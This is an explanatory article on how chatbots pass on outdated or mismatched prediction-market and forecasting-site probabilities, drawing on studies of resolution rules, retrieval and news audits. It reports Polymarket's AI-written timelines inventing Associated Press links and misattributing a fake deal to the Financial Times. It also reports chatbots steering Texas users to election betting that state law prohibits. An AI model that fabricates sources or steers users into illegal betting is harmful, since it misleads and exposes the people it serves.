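# When language models repeat outdated or mismatched forecasts as current answers

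## When does a forecast answer the question someone asked?

A forecast is a probability, or a date or quantity with its uncertainty, for a stated question at a stated time. The number 40% is a forecast only when it comes with both, as in "a 40% chance of rain in Lisbon tomorrow, as of this morning." Prediction markets, forecasting sites and newspapers publish many forecasts, and chatbots built on large language models can look them up while composing an answer. A user who asks how likely a war or an election is may therefore get a forecast that someone else made some time ago for a slightly different question. That forecast may have been very good for its original question when it was made. Relaying a forecast means giving it as the answer without saying that it is old or belongs to a different question.

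### How a price comes to stand for a probability

On Polymarket, a large online prediction market, people trade Yes shares that pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) gives the example of an 8-cent share that pays if Donald Trump wins the 2024 US presidential election. Trump won, so a buyer at that price made 92 cents; if he had lost, the buyer would have lost the 8 cents. Anyone who thought Trump's chances were above 8% had a reason to buy, and anyone who thought they were lower had a reason to sell. The price settles where the two sides balance, and readers take 8 cents to mean an 8% chance.

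That reading needs an argument, as the economist Charles Manski pointed out in 2004, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, supplied one. Suppose a trader with wealth *y* believes that the event has probability *q*, while the contract sells at price *p*. If each doubling of wealth is worth the same to the trader, the best number of contracts to buy is

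*y* (*q* − *p*) / [*p* (1 − *p*)]

where a negative number means a sale. The market clears when all purchases and sales add up to zero. The term *p* (1 − *p*) is the same for everyone and drops out, so the price must equal the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. Manski had considered traders who do not mind risk at all and stake everything they own. With such traders, a price of 33 cents marks the 67th percentile of beliefs and not the average. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that under more usual attitudes to risk the gap between price and average belief is small, typically within a percentage point when beliefs are moderately spread, and widest near 0 and 1.

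Traders' average belief can still be consistently wrong. Le's *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) compared 353 million trades on Polymarket and on Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange, with the outcomes. Political prices were too close to 50%. On Kalshi, a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before the end corresponded to a probability of roughly 83%. Weather prices in the last two days were too extreme. Long shots may also be mispriced, but this is disputed. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar overall, but gained 4.1 cents when they grouped related contracts and weighted each group equally. So a price is a reasonable first estimate of a probability, with an error that depends on the subject and on how much time is left.

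The price shown on a prediction market can be out of date. Polymarket displays the midpoint between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell. If the two are more than 10 cents apart, it displays the price of the last trade instead. In a market with little trading, that trade may have happened days ago.

Metaculus, the best-known forecasting site in this field, asks people for their probabilities directly and combines them into a "Community Prediction", a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. It also takes forecasts of dates and quantities. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, forecasters on the site buy no shares and stake no money, but compete for accuracy rankings, medals and tournament prizes.

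A forecast on the site stays in force until its maker changes or withdraws it, so the Community Prediction can move even when nobody changes their estimate. In an example from the site's help pages, one forecaster enters 80% and another 60% on the first day of a question. A third joins at 20% on the second day, and the 60% forecaster later withdraws. The Community Prediction goes from 70% to 60% to 50%. A number copied from such a page therefore reflects the forecasts of a particular set of people on a particular day.

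### What the rules of a question do

Each of these forecasts depends on resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether a question ends as yes or no. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract between the site and its forecasters. In its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, Metaculus tells question writers to define their terms, name an authoritative source, deal with borderline cases and provide a fallback in case the source stops publishing. The guidelines also include a test credited to Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who studies forecasting, which is whether a clairvoyant with a full view of the future could tell you if the criteria had been met. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails this test, but a question on whether the US will drop from first place in the International Monetary Fund's yearly GDP ranking by 2050 passes.

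Forecasts are judged by a question's resolution rules, so a careful forecaster predicts the outcome under those rules, which can differ from what a casual reader takes the question to mean. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a Polymarket question on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would appear in a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. Zelenskyy attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Traders, who had traded more than $200 million in the market, disagreed about whether that was a suit, and holders of a digital token voted to resolve the question as No.

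Doubt of this kind can drive the price. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes a market on Iran with a deadline of 30 April, where the price dropped almost to zero because traders agreed, wrongly, that an operation to rescue an F-15E did not meet the criteria. Anyone who quoted that price as the chance of a military event would have been reporting how traders interpreted the criteria.

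Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, found formal disputes in 1,634 of 529,408 Polymarket markets, or 0.31%. The rate ranged from 0.08% for markets settled by an automatic price feed to 3.79% for those settled by an entertainment-industry source, such as a box-office tracker, though the higher figure is based on only 18 disputes. Each additional school grade of reading difficulty in the rules was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute. Metaculus has historically had to annul about 8% of its questions, according to Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. The two rates measure different things, and neither includes the more common case in which the rules work but the reader had a different question in mind.

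Disputes are also hard to predict from a market's text. Wen and colleagues gave four language models the rules and dates of equal numbers of disputed and undisputed markets. The best model classified 57% of them correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

### The parts of a forecast question

A forecast question names an event, a place or entity, and a threshold where one applies. It also sets a deadline by which the event must happen for the answer to be yes. Some questions include a condition, such as "if the bill passes". Each question also needs a way to decide the outcome, such as an official statistic, a newspaper report or a panel. The forecast also has an as-of date, which is when someone made the forecast or read the market price.

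A forecast answers a question only if both refer to the same event. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from a company that sells automated forecasts, uses the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" For Waymo, a self-driving taxi firm, "expand" could mean issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger, and these may happen months apart. The entity and place must also match, because a forecast for a parent company is weak evidence about one subsidiary, and a national figure may not hold for a province.

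Polymarket's contracts on a US strike on Iran show how a forecast's probability depends on its deadline. Polymarket listed the question with 63 different deadlines in 2026. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) reports that on 21 February, the contract for a strike by 28 February traded at 0.20, the one for 31 March at 0.63 and the one for 31 December at 0.75. These prices were consistent, because a strike by the end of February would also count as a strike by either later deadline. The strike came on 28 February. A chatbot that found only one of the three pages could have reported "the market's probability of a US strike on Iran" as 20%, 63% or 75%, depending on the page.

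It is easy to drop the condition when copying a conditional forecast. Metaculus runs "conditional pairs", which ask for the probability of one event if another happens and, separately, if it does not. Once the outcome of the other event is known, the site annuls the half whose condition was not met. Forecasts from that half estimated the event's probability only under that condition, not its overall probability.

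The source that settles a question matters most when sources disagree or give no answer. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) reports leaving out a market on the ranking of AI models because its rules did not specify which ranking counted, and plausible rankings can disagree on the same day. Gil recounts an older case in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*. The betting exchange Tradesports ran a contract on a North Korean missile test that required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched the missile, but the department declined to comment, so the contract ended as No.

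A forecast has a scope mismatch when its question differs from the one asked in event, threshold, place, deadline, condition or deciding source. A forecast is stale when its as-of date is old enough that a well-informed forecaster would now give a different number. A forecast about tonight's vote can go stale within the hour, while one about 2060 may stay current for a year.

Being outdated and being mismatched are separate faults in principle, but a relative date can cause both. "Within six months" on a page from March means by September, but pasted into an answer in December, it seems to mean by June. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* calls for absolute dates for a similar reason, since people read questions long after they are written. A date on the page may not help either. Metaculus questions have an open date, a close date and a resolution date, which is often only a guess, but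 none of these is the as-of date of the forecast. FutureSearch asks its customers to include that date with the price, as in "0.62 as of 2026-06-30".

### How question writers sort their own mistakes

Gil describes three ways a forecast question can fail. It can be ambiguous, so nobody can be sure how it should resolve; misaligned, so it resolves clearly but on something other than what the asker cared about; or uncompelling, so few people bother to forecast it. The missile contract is Gil's example of misalignment. Gil notes that when forecasters expect a question's rules to diverge from what the asker meant, they forecast the rules, and the asker gets a number about the wrong thing. If they don't expect this, they forecast what the asker meant, and the asker gets a useful number but the forecasters lose. Someone who later sees the number on another site has little way of telling which happened.

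*Best practices for question writing* has a more detailed list that includes "spurious resolutions", which fit the wording of a question but not its purpose. For example, a warship could settle a question about deadly incidents in the contested South China Sea by accidentally running over a fishing boat. The list also includes "trivial pathways", where an unrelated factor decides the result. A question about how quickly an AI program can learn a video game may depend entirely on whether a laboratory chooses to build a new program. FutureSearch's guide is closest to the chatbot's situation. It warns against vague events, missing deadlines and paraphrasing the fine print of a market. FutureSearch considers paraphrasing the most common reason for a forecast to disagree with a market "for the wrong reason", and a paraphrase that leaves out borderline cases loses the details that decide close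 calls.

All three lists help an author fix a single question. Relaying a forecast involves two questions, the one that was forecast and the one the user asked, and they can differ even when both are clear. For example, a market might be on whether a parliament will pass a bill by June, while the user wants to know whether the law will take effect by June. A forecast for the first question doesn't answer the second. Researchers who match markets across platforms have to deal with such pairs, but the advice for question writers mostly doesn't cover them.

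### Retrieval, and an early election

A language model learns from text that ends at some date, so for current events it depends on retrieval, which means fetching web pages, documents or data feeds while it answers. Bosse and colleagues built a forecasting system in which a program with search tools first gathered evidence from the web on each question, and a model then read the findings and assigned a probability. Some models made their forecasts well after the search, so the researchers told every model that the current date was the day of the search. This kept the date the models assumed consistent with the evidence. An ordinary chatbot doesn't match the dates this way, and the pages it fetches may come from any date.

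Suppose that on 1 December a user asks a chatbot how likely Country X is to hold an early election this year. The model searches and finds a page dated 1 January that gives a 40% chance that someone will call an early election this year. By 1 December nobody has called one, but the model still answers "40%".

| Part | The user's question | The forecast on the page |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Holding an early election | Calling an early election |
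| Place | Country X | Country X |
| Deadline | 31 December | 31 December |
| Condition | None | None |
| Deciding source | Not stated | Not stated |
| As-of date needed or given | 1 December | 1 January |

The answer has two faults. First, it is out of date, because the forecast covered the whole year and eleven months have since passed without a call. Second, there is a scope mismatch, because the page forecast whether an election would be called this year and the user asked whether one would be held. If the government calls an election in December, it may well set polling day for the new year, so the answer would be yes to the page's question and no to the user's. The reverse cannot happen here, because no call was outstanding on 1 January and any early election held this year must therefore also be called this year. The page need not be wrong, since 40% may have been a sound forecast of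 a call when it was published.

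## How do published forecasts reach chatbot answers, and what has gone wrong?

The chatbot in the early-election example took its "40%" from a page it found by searching. It could also have reproduced the number from its training data, or received it through a data feed its developer licenses from a prediction market. Each route loses different parts of a forecast, and the same forecast can pass through several of them. A newspaper may print a price from a live feed, a search engine may return the article months later, and a developer may eventually train a new model on it.

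### Numbers remembered from training

A model that answers without searching relies on what it learned in training. OpenAI's *Web search* (2025), a guide for people who use ChatGPT at work, contrasts this built-in knowledge with search and recommends search for facts that change daily, monthly or yearly. Market prices can change by the minute, so a price learned in training is rarely current.

The as-of date is the easiest part of a forecast to lose. A model may see dozens of articles about one election during training, each quoting the odds from a different day. When it answers from memory, it has no article to check, so the number it recalls could come from any of those days. The resolution criteria are probably also missing, because news articles seldom print them in full.

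When a chatbot gives an outdated answer, it is hard to tell from the answer alone whether the information came from its training data or an old web page. When the BBC tested chatbots on its own news in early 2025, ChatGPT named Rishi Sunak as the UK's prime minister and Nicola Sturgeon as Scotland's first minister, the news site DIGIT reported. Both had left office, and either source could explain the mistake. The source was clearer in Copilot's case because it had referred to out-of-date articles for news about Scottish independence.

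### Pages found by search

A chatbot can change the user's question before it searches the web. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Search* explains that ChatGPT typically rewrites the question into one or more search queries, reads the first results and may then send narrower queries. In its example, a researcher asks for "the latest" on cancer drugs that target a molecule called CCR8, and ChatGPT searches for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", adding a year the researcher didn't type. Similar rewriting could turn "Will Country X hold an early election this year?" into "Country X early election odds 2026", which keeps the deadline but no longer specifies whether the election must be held or only called by then.

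ChatGPT may also add the user's approximate location to a query, along with facts it has saved about the user. Location helps with questions about restaurants, but it comes from the user's internet address and can be wrong. If a user asks about "the next election", ChatGPT could in principle look for the wrong country's election.

The search then returns pages, which may not include the best match. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots with web search switched on, using questions about the top fifteen stories a day from each of six regional BBC News services. The chatbots gave 12,600 answers over two weeks in February 2026, and 1,497 were wrong, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), which describes the same study in less detail. In 38.8% of the errors, the chatbot had failed to find relevant material. In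 another 32.7%, it had found a page on the same topic with different facts and answered from that, with little or no sign of the switch.

One question was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC's Hindi service had reported 7%, but the chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%. Such substitutions made up about 4% of all answers, right and wrong. When the chatbots found the right source, they almost always gave the right answer. The study covered facts in the news and did not look at forecasts separately, but a chatbot that substitutes one page for another on the same topic could also substitute one prediction market for another on the same election.

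The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters*, which reviews published research, reports that chatbots cite syndicated or AI-summarised copies of articles in preference to the originals. A copy can show the date it was copied, which makes a forecast look newer than it is.

Market pages have the same problem. Orrery, a website that republishes Polymarket's data, has a page titled *ChatGPT Outage by February 28?* for a market on whether ChatGPT would have an outage by 28 February 2026. On 13 June, 105 days after the deadline, the page's FAQ still gave the market's "current" probability as 100%, up 77.5 percentage points "in the last 24 hours". The same page showed no trading in those 24 hours. The market had settled as Yes, and the jump was probably left over from the last days of trading.

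The rest of the page has the labels "Historical archive" and "Resolved YES", and a note to treat the numbers as the last known ones. A careful reader would notice these, but a search tool may pass a model only an extract, and the FAQ entry makes sense on its own. Its timestamp, precise to the second, is the time Orrery fetched the data, not the time of the last trade. Hypothetically, a chatbot asked in June how likely a ChatGPT outage was could have answered "100%" and given a June date for it, so checking for a recent date isn't enough.

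Some pages have no as-of date. An unofficial copy of *8. AI a central issue in the 2026 U.S. midterms*, a market on the play-money forecasting site Manifold, shows an undated "63% chance" and the date 31 December, which appears to be when the market closes. The market's creator promises to resolve it according to what the Forbes columnist who made the prediction later writes about it, so 63% was the chance that the columnist would call the prediction correct. Someone who reads only the title and the number would not know who decides the outcome or see the date.

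A price quoted in an article can remain there long after the contest it refers to is over. Free Systems' *An agentic experiment in Texas* covers the state's 2026 Senate primaries and gives the odds for Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, as 82% on Kalshi and 83% on Polymarket, both for the Republican primary. By October, Paxton was running in the general election against James Talarico, a Democrat. A search for Paxton's Senate odds on Kalshi could have returned the older article, which had the right candidate, office and exchange but the wrong contest.

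### Prices from a data feed

A licensed data feed should help with old prices, because the price is fetched when the user asks. OpenAI launched search in ChatGPT in 2024 with outside data providers for weather, stocks, sports and news. For business and university customers, OpenAI says it sends such providers structured data drawn from the user's prompt, and they return sports results, financial figures and other timely information. This should work well for a question that fits into a few fields, such as two teams and a date, but a condition or an unusual definition will be lost unless it has its own field.

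Prediction markets have recently become data providers too. CNN receives Kalshi's prices in real time for free, under a deal reported in Axios' *CNN strikes prediction data partnership with Kalshi*, and shows them in an on-air ticker. The Next Web's *OpenAI is showing Kalshi’s World Cup odds inside ChatGPT* also lists a deal between Polymarket and Dow Jones, the publisher of the Wall Street Journal, and Google's use of both exchanges' prices in its search results and on Google Finance. Many people consult these markets without planning to trade, including roughly 75% of Kalshi's visitors, according to Fortune (2026). The CNN ticker is current while it is on air, but a price that a journalist quotes in an article doesn't update when the market moves.

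In July 2026, ChatGPT began showing Kalshi's odds for football World Cup matches. The New York Times first reported this. Dellinger (2026), in *Kalshi Odds in ChatGPT is the Peanut Butter and Chocolate*, noted that the companies had not announced the arrangement and that the results did not disclose whether anyone had paid for it. The fullest account of how it worked is DeFi Rate's *OpenAI Begins Showing Kalshi World Cup Odds in ChatGPT Search Results*. DeFi Rate earns money from betting promotions, including sign-up codes for Kalshi and Polymarket, so it has an interest in publicity for the exchanges.

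DeFi Rate found that searches for "World Cup today", "World Cup Wednesday" and "France vs Spain World Cup" produced a card with odds for the match, such as 59% for France and 41% for Spain. Searches for "World Cup", "World Cup winner" and "World Cup England" did not. An upcoming match seems to have triggered the card whether or not the user wanted a forecast, so someone who typed "World Cup today" to find out the kick-off time would have seen a probability.

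Each card was labelled "Source: Kalshi", but the label wasn't clickable. Kalshi was also missing from the list of linked sources under the answer, even when that list included news organisations. Users therefore had no direct way to reach the contract, read its rules or see when the price had last changed.

DeFi Rate also compared the cards with the prices on Kalshi's own site at the same time. For both semi-finals they differed by about one percentage point, and the outlet suggested that the cards might not update in real time, although The Next Web had described the odds as "real-time". Rounding could also explain a gap of that size, and two comparisons are too few to tell. A one-point error before a match is harmless for nearly any purpose. A delay during play could be much worse, because a single goal can move the odds a long way, but DeFi Rate reports no test during a match.

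The two outlets also described the event differently. The Next Web wrote that ChatGPT gave France a chance of roughly 60% "to beat" Spain, while DeFi Rate wrote of France "advancing". These can differ in a knockout match, since a team can advance on penalties after a draw, and many bets on a win count only the first 90 minutes. The percentages on the card added up to 100 without including a draw, so "advancing" is probably right. A chatbot that later found The Next Web's article could report a slightly different event.

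OpenAI's help page still included its answer about Kalshi and the World Cup on 13 August, several weeks after the final. By 26 October, OpenAI had replaced the page with a rewritten one, *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, which didn't mention Kalshi. OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced the end of the feature. It probably lapsed with the tournament, since the company had always tied it to World Cup searches.

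The new page warns that search results and citations can be "incomplete, outdated, or incorrect". OpenAI advises users to open the cited source, check that it supports the answer and look at its date. This advice is sensible for a news article, but users could not follow it for the World Cup cards, which had no source to open.

Even a current feed can mislead if the user doesn't know what settles the market. During the World Cup final, a Fox sportscaster mistook Matt Damon for Brad Pitt, and several news organisations reported that Pitt was in the stadium. Kalshi had a market on who would attend, and some of those organisations were among the sources it used to settle such questions. WNYC's *Feds probe 'mention markets' amid White House Kalshi controversy* reports that Kalshi followed its rules and settled the market on Pitt attending, though he wasn't there. A chatbot that relied on the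 settled market would have had a current but false answer from the official feed.

### How even odds became a deal

On its busiest markets, Polymarket publishes an AI-written timeline next to the price, with short entries that link price movements to news events. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University downloaded every timeline from markets with at least $1 million at stake, a total of 152 markets and more than 65,000 entries. The Columbia Journalism Review published the results in August 2026 as *Polymarket’s AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information*.

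The researchers found 353 web addresses in the timelines that looked like links to Associated Press stories, and the agency confirmed that none was real. One accompanied an entry falsely reporting that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic member of Congress, had announced a run for president. A later entry attributed a 40% fall in her price to a fundraising shortfall and cited another nonexistent Associated Press page.

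These figures don't give an overall error rate, because the 353 addresses all concern one news agency, the errors clustered in election markets, and the sample left out smaller markets. The invented explanations still make it hard to judge whether a price is stale. The obvious check is to look for news since the as-of date, but some of the news on these pages never happened, even though the price movements beside it were real.

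The most relevant case involved an actual forecast. On 23 May, the Financial Times reported that the US and Iran were "edging closer" to an agreement and that President Trump put the odds at 50/50. Pravda Trump, a website in a pro-Russian network, turned this into a story about a completed deal. An entry on Polymarket then stated that the Financial Times had reported a deal, but linked to Pravda Trump. No news organisation had reported a deal, because there was none. CJR concludes that the entry appears to have drawn on Pravda Trump's version rather than the original article.

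A forecast that gave a deal a 50% chance became a report that the deal had happened, attributed to the newspaper that had printed the forecast. The distortion began on Pravda Trump's site, so a model could have produced the error even if it summarised the page accurately. The incorrect attribution to the newspaper was added later, and it is unclear which program added it. CJR traced the search results to a start-up called Linkup but couldn't establish whether Polymarket displays them directly or uses them to write its own summaries. Polymarket labels the timelines as experimental and did not answer a detailed list of questions.

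Polymarket cites the network behind Pravda Trump more than a thousand times, and dozens of those citations are labeled with the name of another outlet, such as Reuters. An AI system writes the timeline, which appears on the page that a chatbot may open to look up a price. The chatbot could therefore pick up a sound probability and a false account of the news from the same page.

### What audits have counted

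Several groups have tested how often AI assistants give outdated answers, mostly to questions of fact. In October 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published a study in which 22 organisations in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. It found that 45% of the answers misrepresented the news in some way, as reported in Above the Law's *Stat(s) Of The Week* (2025). A smaller BBC study that February had found 51%, according to Tech Brew (2025). Neither figure is a rate of outdated answers. TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* lists outdated information as one of several faults in the later study, with bad sourcing the most common.

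Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has since begun a series of chatbot tests with timeliness as one of five criteria. Its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of those questions. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports mixed results. The chatbots answered many questions accurately, but they sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several also gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied in all four nations. Answers to ordinary questions about rights and benefits can therefore be outdated or mismatched, as in the early-election example.

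The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a much larger audit for the 2026 US midterm elections. By late October, the audit had covered 151,872 answers from seven AI products. The researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to match what voters type. Gardner reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of a sample of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. On voting questions, one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

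McQue (2026) covered the findings for the US broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's summary of that story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), reports that OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Among the errors it describes, Claude gave voter registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

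Some of the audit's questions asked for a race's projected winner, which is a forecast, but Gardner doesn't report results for these separately. A wrong registration date is also easier to score than an old probability. A scorer can check the date on an official website, but checking the probability requires knowing what the market showed at that hour and which contract the chatbot had read.

A model that is good at refuting false claims can still repeat outdated or mismatched forecasts. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested six models on the US elections, partly with English prompts that contained false or misleading claims. All six refuted most of the claims, and no model affirmed them more than 4% of the time. But the forecast a chatbot repeats is usually an accurate record of what a market once showed, so there may be no false claim to refute.

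Noticing a problem also doesn't guarantee a good answer. In a second test, the BBC News study changed one detail in each question, such as who had said something. Gemini 3 Pro noticed 80% of these changes but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. Stanford HAI reports that Grok 4 noticed 59% and answered 70% correctly, because its searches often turned up the right facts anyway. Developers have since released newer models, so the exact percentages may be out of date.

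Accuracy also varies by language. ISD found that the accuracy of three of the six models it tested fell by more than 20% in Spanish. In the BBC News study, accuracy averaged 79.3% for the Hindi service and at least 88.9% for every other service, and the most-cited website for the Hindi questions was English Wikipedia. When fewer pages are available in the user's language, a chatbot is more likely to use one that covers something slightly different.

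No published study appears to count how often chatbots repeat old or mismatched forecasts. The public relations firm 5WPR counted how often 288 AI answers named or cited prediction-market companies, but this measured the companies' visibility, not the odds in the answers.

The closest thing to a count comes from a Princeton University study, *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026). Prem and Kshirsagar told five chatbots that they lived in Austin and wanted to bet $100 on the Senate race between Paxton and Talarico, and asked for "the odds right now" and where to place the bet. They ran this test ten times with each chatbot. In 48 of the 50 runs, the chatbot directed them to a prediction market, although Texas law prohibits betting on elections.

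Prem and Kshirsagar were studying legal safeguards, so they recorded whether each answer quoted odds but not whether the odds were current or belonged to the right contest. They published screenshots of every run. Someone could compare the odds in them with the exchanges' trading records for the same days to get a first count of outdated or mismatched odds, though only for one race and for users who explicitly asked for the latest number.

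## How much can a difference in wording change the probability?

Some differences in wording barely change the probability, while others separate an almost certain event from a very unlikely one. Counting the mismatched odds in chatbot answers would therefore show how often the problem occurs, but not how large the errors are. Listing the outcomes that would make the answer to each question "yes" helps show how much a difference in wording matters.

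### Questions as sets of outcomes

In *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) compare prediction markets by the set of possible futures in which each market resolves to yes. Two markets are equivalent if their sets are identical, even if their wording differs. One market is narrower than another if its set lies entirely inside the other's. For example, a market on Donald Trump receiving at least 300 Electoral College votes in 2024 is narrower than a market on him being elected president that year, because 270 votes are enough to win.

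Gebele and Matthes call all remaining pairs "independent", and give the example of a market on Democrats winning the Senate in the same election. They use the word more loosely than in probability theory, where two events are independent if learning about one would not change the probability of the other. Presidential and Senate races on the same day influence each other, so a forecast for a question that is "independent" in the looser sense can still be useful evidence. It usually sets no strict limit on the answer, but if two candidates are competing for one office, a 60% chance for one leaves at most 40% for the other.

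A narrower question does set a limit. Every outcome that makes it end as yes also makes the wider question end as yes, so

P(wider) = P(narrower) + P(wider but not narrower)

The last term cannot be negative, so the narrower question is at most as likely as the wider one.

Traders have a reason to keep prices in this order. Take two contracts on the 2028 US presidential election, one that pays if any Republican wins and one that pays only if J.D. Vance does. Suppose the first costs 25 cents and the second 30. A trader could buy Yes on "any Republican" for 25 cents and No on Vance for 70 cents, spending 95 cents in total. If Vance wins, the first contract pays a dollar. If a Democrat wins, the second pays. If a different Republican wins, both do. The trader makes at least 5 cents whatever happens. (Gebele and Matthes describe the payout of such a pair as exactly one dollar, but it is two dollars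 in the last case.)

A mismatched forecast can therefore still be useful. A forecast for a narrower question than the user's sets a minimum for the answer, and one for a wider question sets a maximum. A minimum and a maximum together give a range. On 21 February, Polymarket's contracts for a US strike on Iran stood at 0.63 for a strike by 31 March and 0.75 for one by 31 December, so a model could have told a user who asked about 30 June "between 63% and 75%", which is more accurate than either price alone. With only the contracts for 28 February and 31 December, the range would have been 20% to 75%, which is correct but too wide to be much help. These limits also apply only to the day of the prices.

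### "Held" and "called" on 1 January

In the early-election example, no early election was already pending on 1 January, so one could be held only if it was called first. As of that day, the probability that one would be held, which is what the user asked about, was therefore at most the page's 40% for a call.

How far below 40% it was depends on how long a campaign lasts and when a call is likely:

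P(held) = P(called) × P(held by 31 December, if called)

Suppose Country X always votes 45 days after an election is called, and a call is equally likely on every day of the year. A call in the last 45 days would come too late for a vote this year. If the chance of a call this year is 40%, the chance of a vote this year is 0.40 × 320/365, or about 35%. If the government is instead expected to fall over its budget in December, half of the likely calls might come too late, and the chance of a vote would be 20%. The chance of a vote is at most 40% in both cases, but choosing between 35% and 20% takes some knowledge of the country's politics.

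The limit also depends on the government not having already called an election, which neither question mentions. If it had called one the previous December for a February vote, the country could have held an early election without another call. "Held" would then not have been narrower than "called", and 40% would not have been the maximum.

### The same event on two platforms

Gebele and Matthes applied these definitions to 102,275 events on ten prediction markets, from 2018 to August 2025. They excluded sports events and sites that use play money or reputation, such as Manifold and Metaculus, so their results apply only to real-money markets. The platforms have no shared list of events and each describes its contracts in its own words, so someone has to read the rules to find out whether two contracts match.

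Checking every pair of events would have taken around ten billion comparisons, so Gebele and Matthes narrowed the candidates in steps. They kept only pairs from different platforms that shared one of twenty subject categories and were open at overlapping times, which left about 10,000 candidates for each market. They then turned each market's title, description and rules into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and kept the twenty closest candidates. Finally, a language model discarded the pairs that clearly didn't match and compared the rest by which outcomes would make each market resolve to yes.

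They needed the last step because similar wording is a poor sign that two questions are the same. On average, the embeddings of a narrower and a wider question were only slightly further apart than those of two equivalent questions. A search tool that ranks pages by similarity alone could easily place a narrower market above the right one.

About 6% of the events had an equivalent, narrower or wider counterpart on another platform. These matched events typically stayed open for several weeks, while the median market in the data lasted just over a day. Gebele and Matthes found 6,709 equivalent relations and 6,421 in which one market was narrower than the other. So a market on another platform that is logically tied to the user's question is almost as likely to be narrower or wider as to be equivalent.

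Gebele and Matthes then compared prices on the seven platforms with good enough data. Even in the busiest matched markets, prices were typically 2–4% away from where they should have been after trading costs, or 2 to 4 cents on a contract that pays a dollar. Some gaps were brief, but many lasted most of the time both markets were open, with one platform consistently higher. A chatbot that quotes Kalshi's price to someone asking about a truly equivalent Polymarket contract will therefore usually be off by only a few percentage points.

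Gebele and Matthes say these gaps persist because closing them is expensive. A trader has to put money into both platforms and leave it there until both markets resolve. In their simulation, a trader who always took the most profitable pair of equivalent contracts made 15 trades in 800 days and earned a return of about 1,219%. Such profits may also have remained available because traders doubted the contracts were equivalent. Someone who buys Yes on one platform and No on the other can lose both stakes if the two platforms settle the event differently.

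This doubt can be justified, as it was for Kalshi's and Polymarket's markets on the highest temperature in New York City. Kalshi used the weather station in Central Park and Polymarket used the one at LaGuardia Airport, and the two often record different temperatures. The matching software wrongly classified the markets as equivalent, and so did the human annotator who checked its work. Gebele and Matthes discovered the mistake only when they rechecked the pairs marked as equivalent, comparing their rules and, where possible, their results.

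It was the only such mistake Gebele and Matthes found, and the method was otherwise accurate. Fewer than 2% of its matches were false, and they report a kappa of 0.94 for agreement between raters on 1,000 difficult pairs, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Still, the annotator was looking for differences and had the rules to hand. A chatbot user who sees "highest temperature in NYC" next to a percentage is much less likely to notice the difference. Either station can be the warmer one, so the price of one temperature market sets no strict limit on the price of the other. One price is probably a good estimate of the other most of the time, but a poor one when the forecast high is close to the contract's threshold.

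Contracts on the 2024 US presidential election differed in much the same way as "called" and "held". Polymarket settled its contract on a Trump victory when the television networks called the race, while Kalshi waited for the inauguration in January. Kalshi's contract was therefore narrower, except in the very unlikely case that the networks called the race against a candidate who later took office. Before the networks' call, the two prices differed by about 3 cents on average and by up to 7 cents for sustained periods.

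Gebele and Matthes treat the different rules as a main source of this gap, but their own calculation is evidence against that. The guaranteed profit they describe comes from buying Yes on Polymarket and No on Kalshi, which works only when Polymarket's contract is cheaper. Polymarket's contract was also wider, so the wording should have made it cost at least as much as Kalshi's and could not have caused the gap whenever that profit was available. A likelier cause is that the exchanges had partly different traders, because Kalshi mainly serves Americans and Polymarket worked under different legal restrictions.

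### Forecasts that assume the event will happen

Some forecasts of dates include a condition that is easy to overlook. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have unusually good forecasting records. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

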